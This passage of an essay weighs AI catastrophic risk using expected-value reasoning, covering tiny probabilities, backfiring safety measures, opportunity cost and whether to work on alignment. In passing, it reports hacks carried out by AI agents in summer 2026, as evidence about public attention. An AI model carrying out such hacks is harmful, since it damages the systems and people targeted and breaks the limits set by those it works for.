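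Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) show in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that the case for preparing for catastrophes is strong even without superintelligence. A 2019 report warned of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments did not act on most such advice, and even after COVID they paid for only a fraction of what experts thought necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor think preparation is even worse in cybersecurity, because hardly anyone in the field models the largest possible failures. They think AI amplifies dangers like these, but that methods such as alignment are the wrong way to deal with them.

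Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on public attention is awkward for their own side. The documented hacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 produced few headlines. Far more people noticed when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning of extinction and accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this kind of attention leads to better policy, and so far nobody knows whether it does.

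Some people who worry about extinction also want a broader movement, and Transformer's April 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that this may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. But in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes that "speculative" risks can be set apart and given low priority. The two sides can still work together on secure software or defences against pandemics, which are worth funding on either view. They disagree about whether such defences would be enough against a superintelligence with bad goals, and the answer determines how much alignment matters.

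### Whether tiny probabilities can justify anything

A large enough loss can make the break-even probability arbitrarily low. If the loss in the first example rises from 10,000 to 10 billion, the expensive measure is worth taking at any probability above 0.00002%. Counting everyone who might ever live can easily produce figures that large. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, this reasoning can be used to defend almost any precaution.

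Most of the estimates in the dispute about AI are not that small. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration ended at 0.12%, or about one in 830. An engineer would not call that chance of a bridge collapsing negligible. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament ended higher, at 0.38%, or about one in 260.

When the chances really are tiny, the listener can ask whether the opposite story is just as plausible. For example, banning some line of research has a remote chance of preventing the discovery that would have saved everyone. If neither story has more evidence than the other, they cancel out, as they did for the dropped pencil. A tiny probability should affect the decision only if there is a specific way for the disaster to happen and some evidence that the measure would help.

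This reply doesn't cover cases where there is good evidence for a very small chance of an enormous loss, and there is no generally accepted rule for what to do in them. A government can at least limit how much it spends on any one danger of this kind, so that it doesn't spend its whole budget because of a single mistaken argument.

### When a measure could do harm

A measure meant to make AI safer can also make it more dangerous. A country that paused alone might let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic wants to study the most advanced models because some dangers may appear only in them, but building them risks speeding up the race it worries about. Researchers still disagree about whether training models on people's ratings of their answers was safety work, because it also made the models more commercially valuable.

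The formula can include this if the share of risk removed is a net figure. Suppose a measure has a 70% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 30% chance of adding a tenth. On average it removes

0.7 × 10% − 0.3 × 10% = 4%

The cheap measure is then worth taking only if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.125%, so people who put it at 0.1% should drop that measure. The expensive one is worth taking only above 50%, so people who estimate 25% should drop it too. If harm were as likely as help, the net share would be zero, and neither measure would be justified however high the probability of catastrophe. The case for a measure therefore also requires evidence that it works.

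Delay can do harm, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify doing nothing. People can begin with measures that are easy to reverse or unlikely to backfire, such as independent testing, and require stronger evidence before taking steps that would be hard to undo.

### What else the effort could achieve

Money and talent spent on AI risk can't also go to malaria, pandemics or the AI problems people already have. This objection is correct, and the cost in the formula should therefore include the good that the same resources would have done elsewhere. If the 0.5 spent on the cheap measure could have bought 2 units of benefit in global health, the cost is 2 and the break-even probability rises from 0.05% to 0.2%. The sceptics should then choose global health, while the concerned group should still fund the cheap measure.

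Safety research has to be compared with the best realistic alternative use of its funding. A company that gave up its safety research would probably spend the money on building faster models rather than on fighting malaria.

### Choosing whether to work on alignment

One person removes only a tiny share of any global risk. Suppose a thousand extra researchers would together remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. If that risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure, they would lower it by 0.038 percentage points, or one in 2.6 million per researcher. With about eight billion people alive, each researcher would still save about 3,000 lives in expectation. The sceptics' figure of 0.12%, treated here as the risk of extinction, gives about 1,000 lives per researcher.

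These totals are less decisive than they look, because the assumption that the thousand researchers would remove a tenth of the risk is invented. If they removed only a thousandth, the superforecasters' figure would imply 30 lives saved per researcher, which many other careers could match. Someone choosing a career should therefore worry less about whether the risk is 0.4% or 4% and more about whether the project could work, whether they would be good at it, and who would do it otherwise.

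A person who gives catastrophe a low probability can sensibly choose to work on alignment if they have an unusual talent for it and a promising project. Someone who gives it a much higher probability but thinks alignment is impossible should look at policy instead. Someone who could do excellent work on pandemics may do more good there, whatever they think of AI.

People deciding whether to work on alignment can also test their ability before committing. Spending a few months repeating a published experiment will teach them more about it than further argument about p(doom). They can then decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. If good behaviour keeps carrying over to new situations as models become more capable, the field may need them less. If alignment methods stop working on stronger models, campaigning for a slowdown may become more useful than developing another training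 method.

The choice also depends on when powerful AI might arrive. Garfinkel remembers people wondering, around 2017, whether to start a doctorate in machine learning, since AGI might arrive before they finished. It didn't, and their skills turned out to be in great demand. Someone starting now has less reason to assume that AGI is more than five years away, but they don't have to bet on it arriving soon or late. They can look for a project that would be useful within a year and would also teach them skills, such as testing or securing AI systems, that they could use if powerful AI takes decades.
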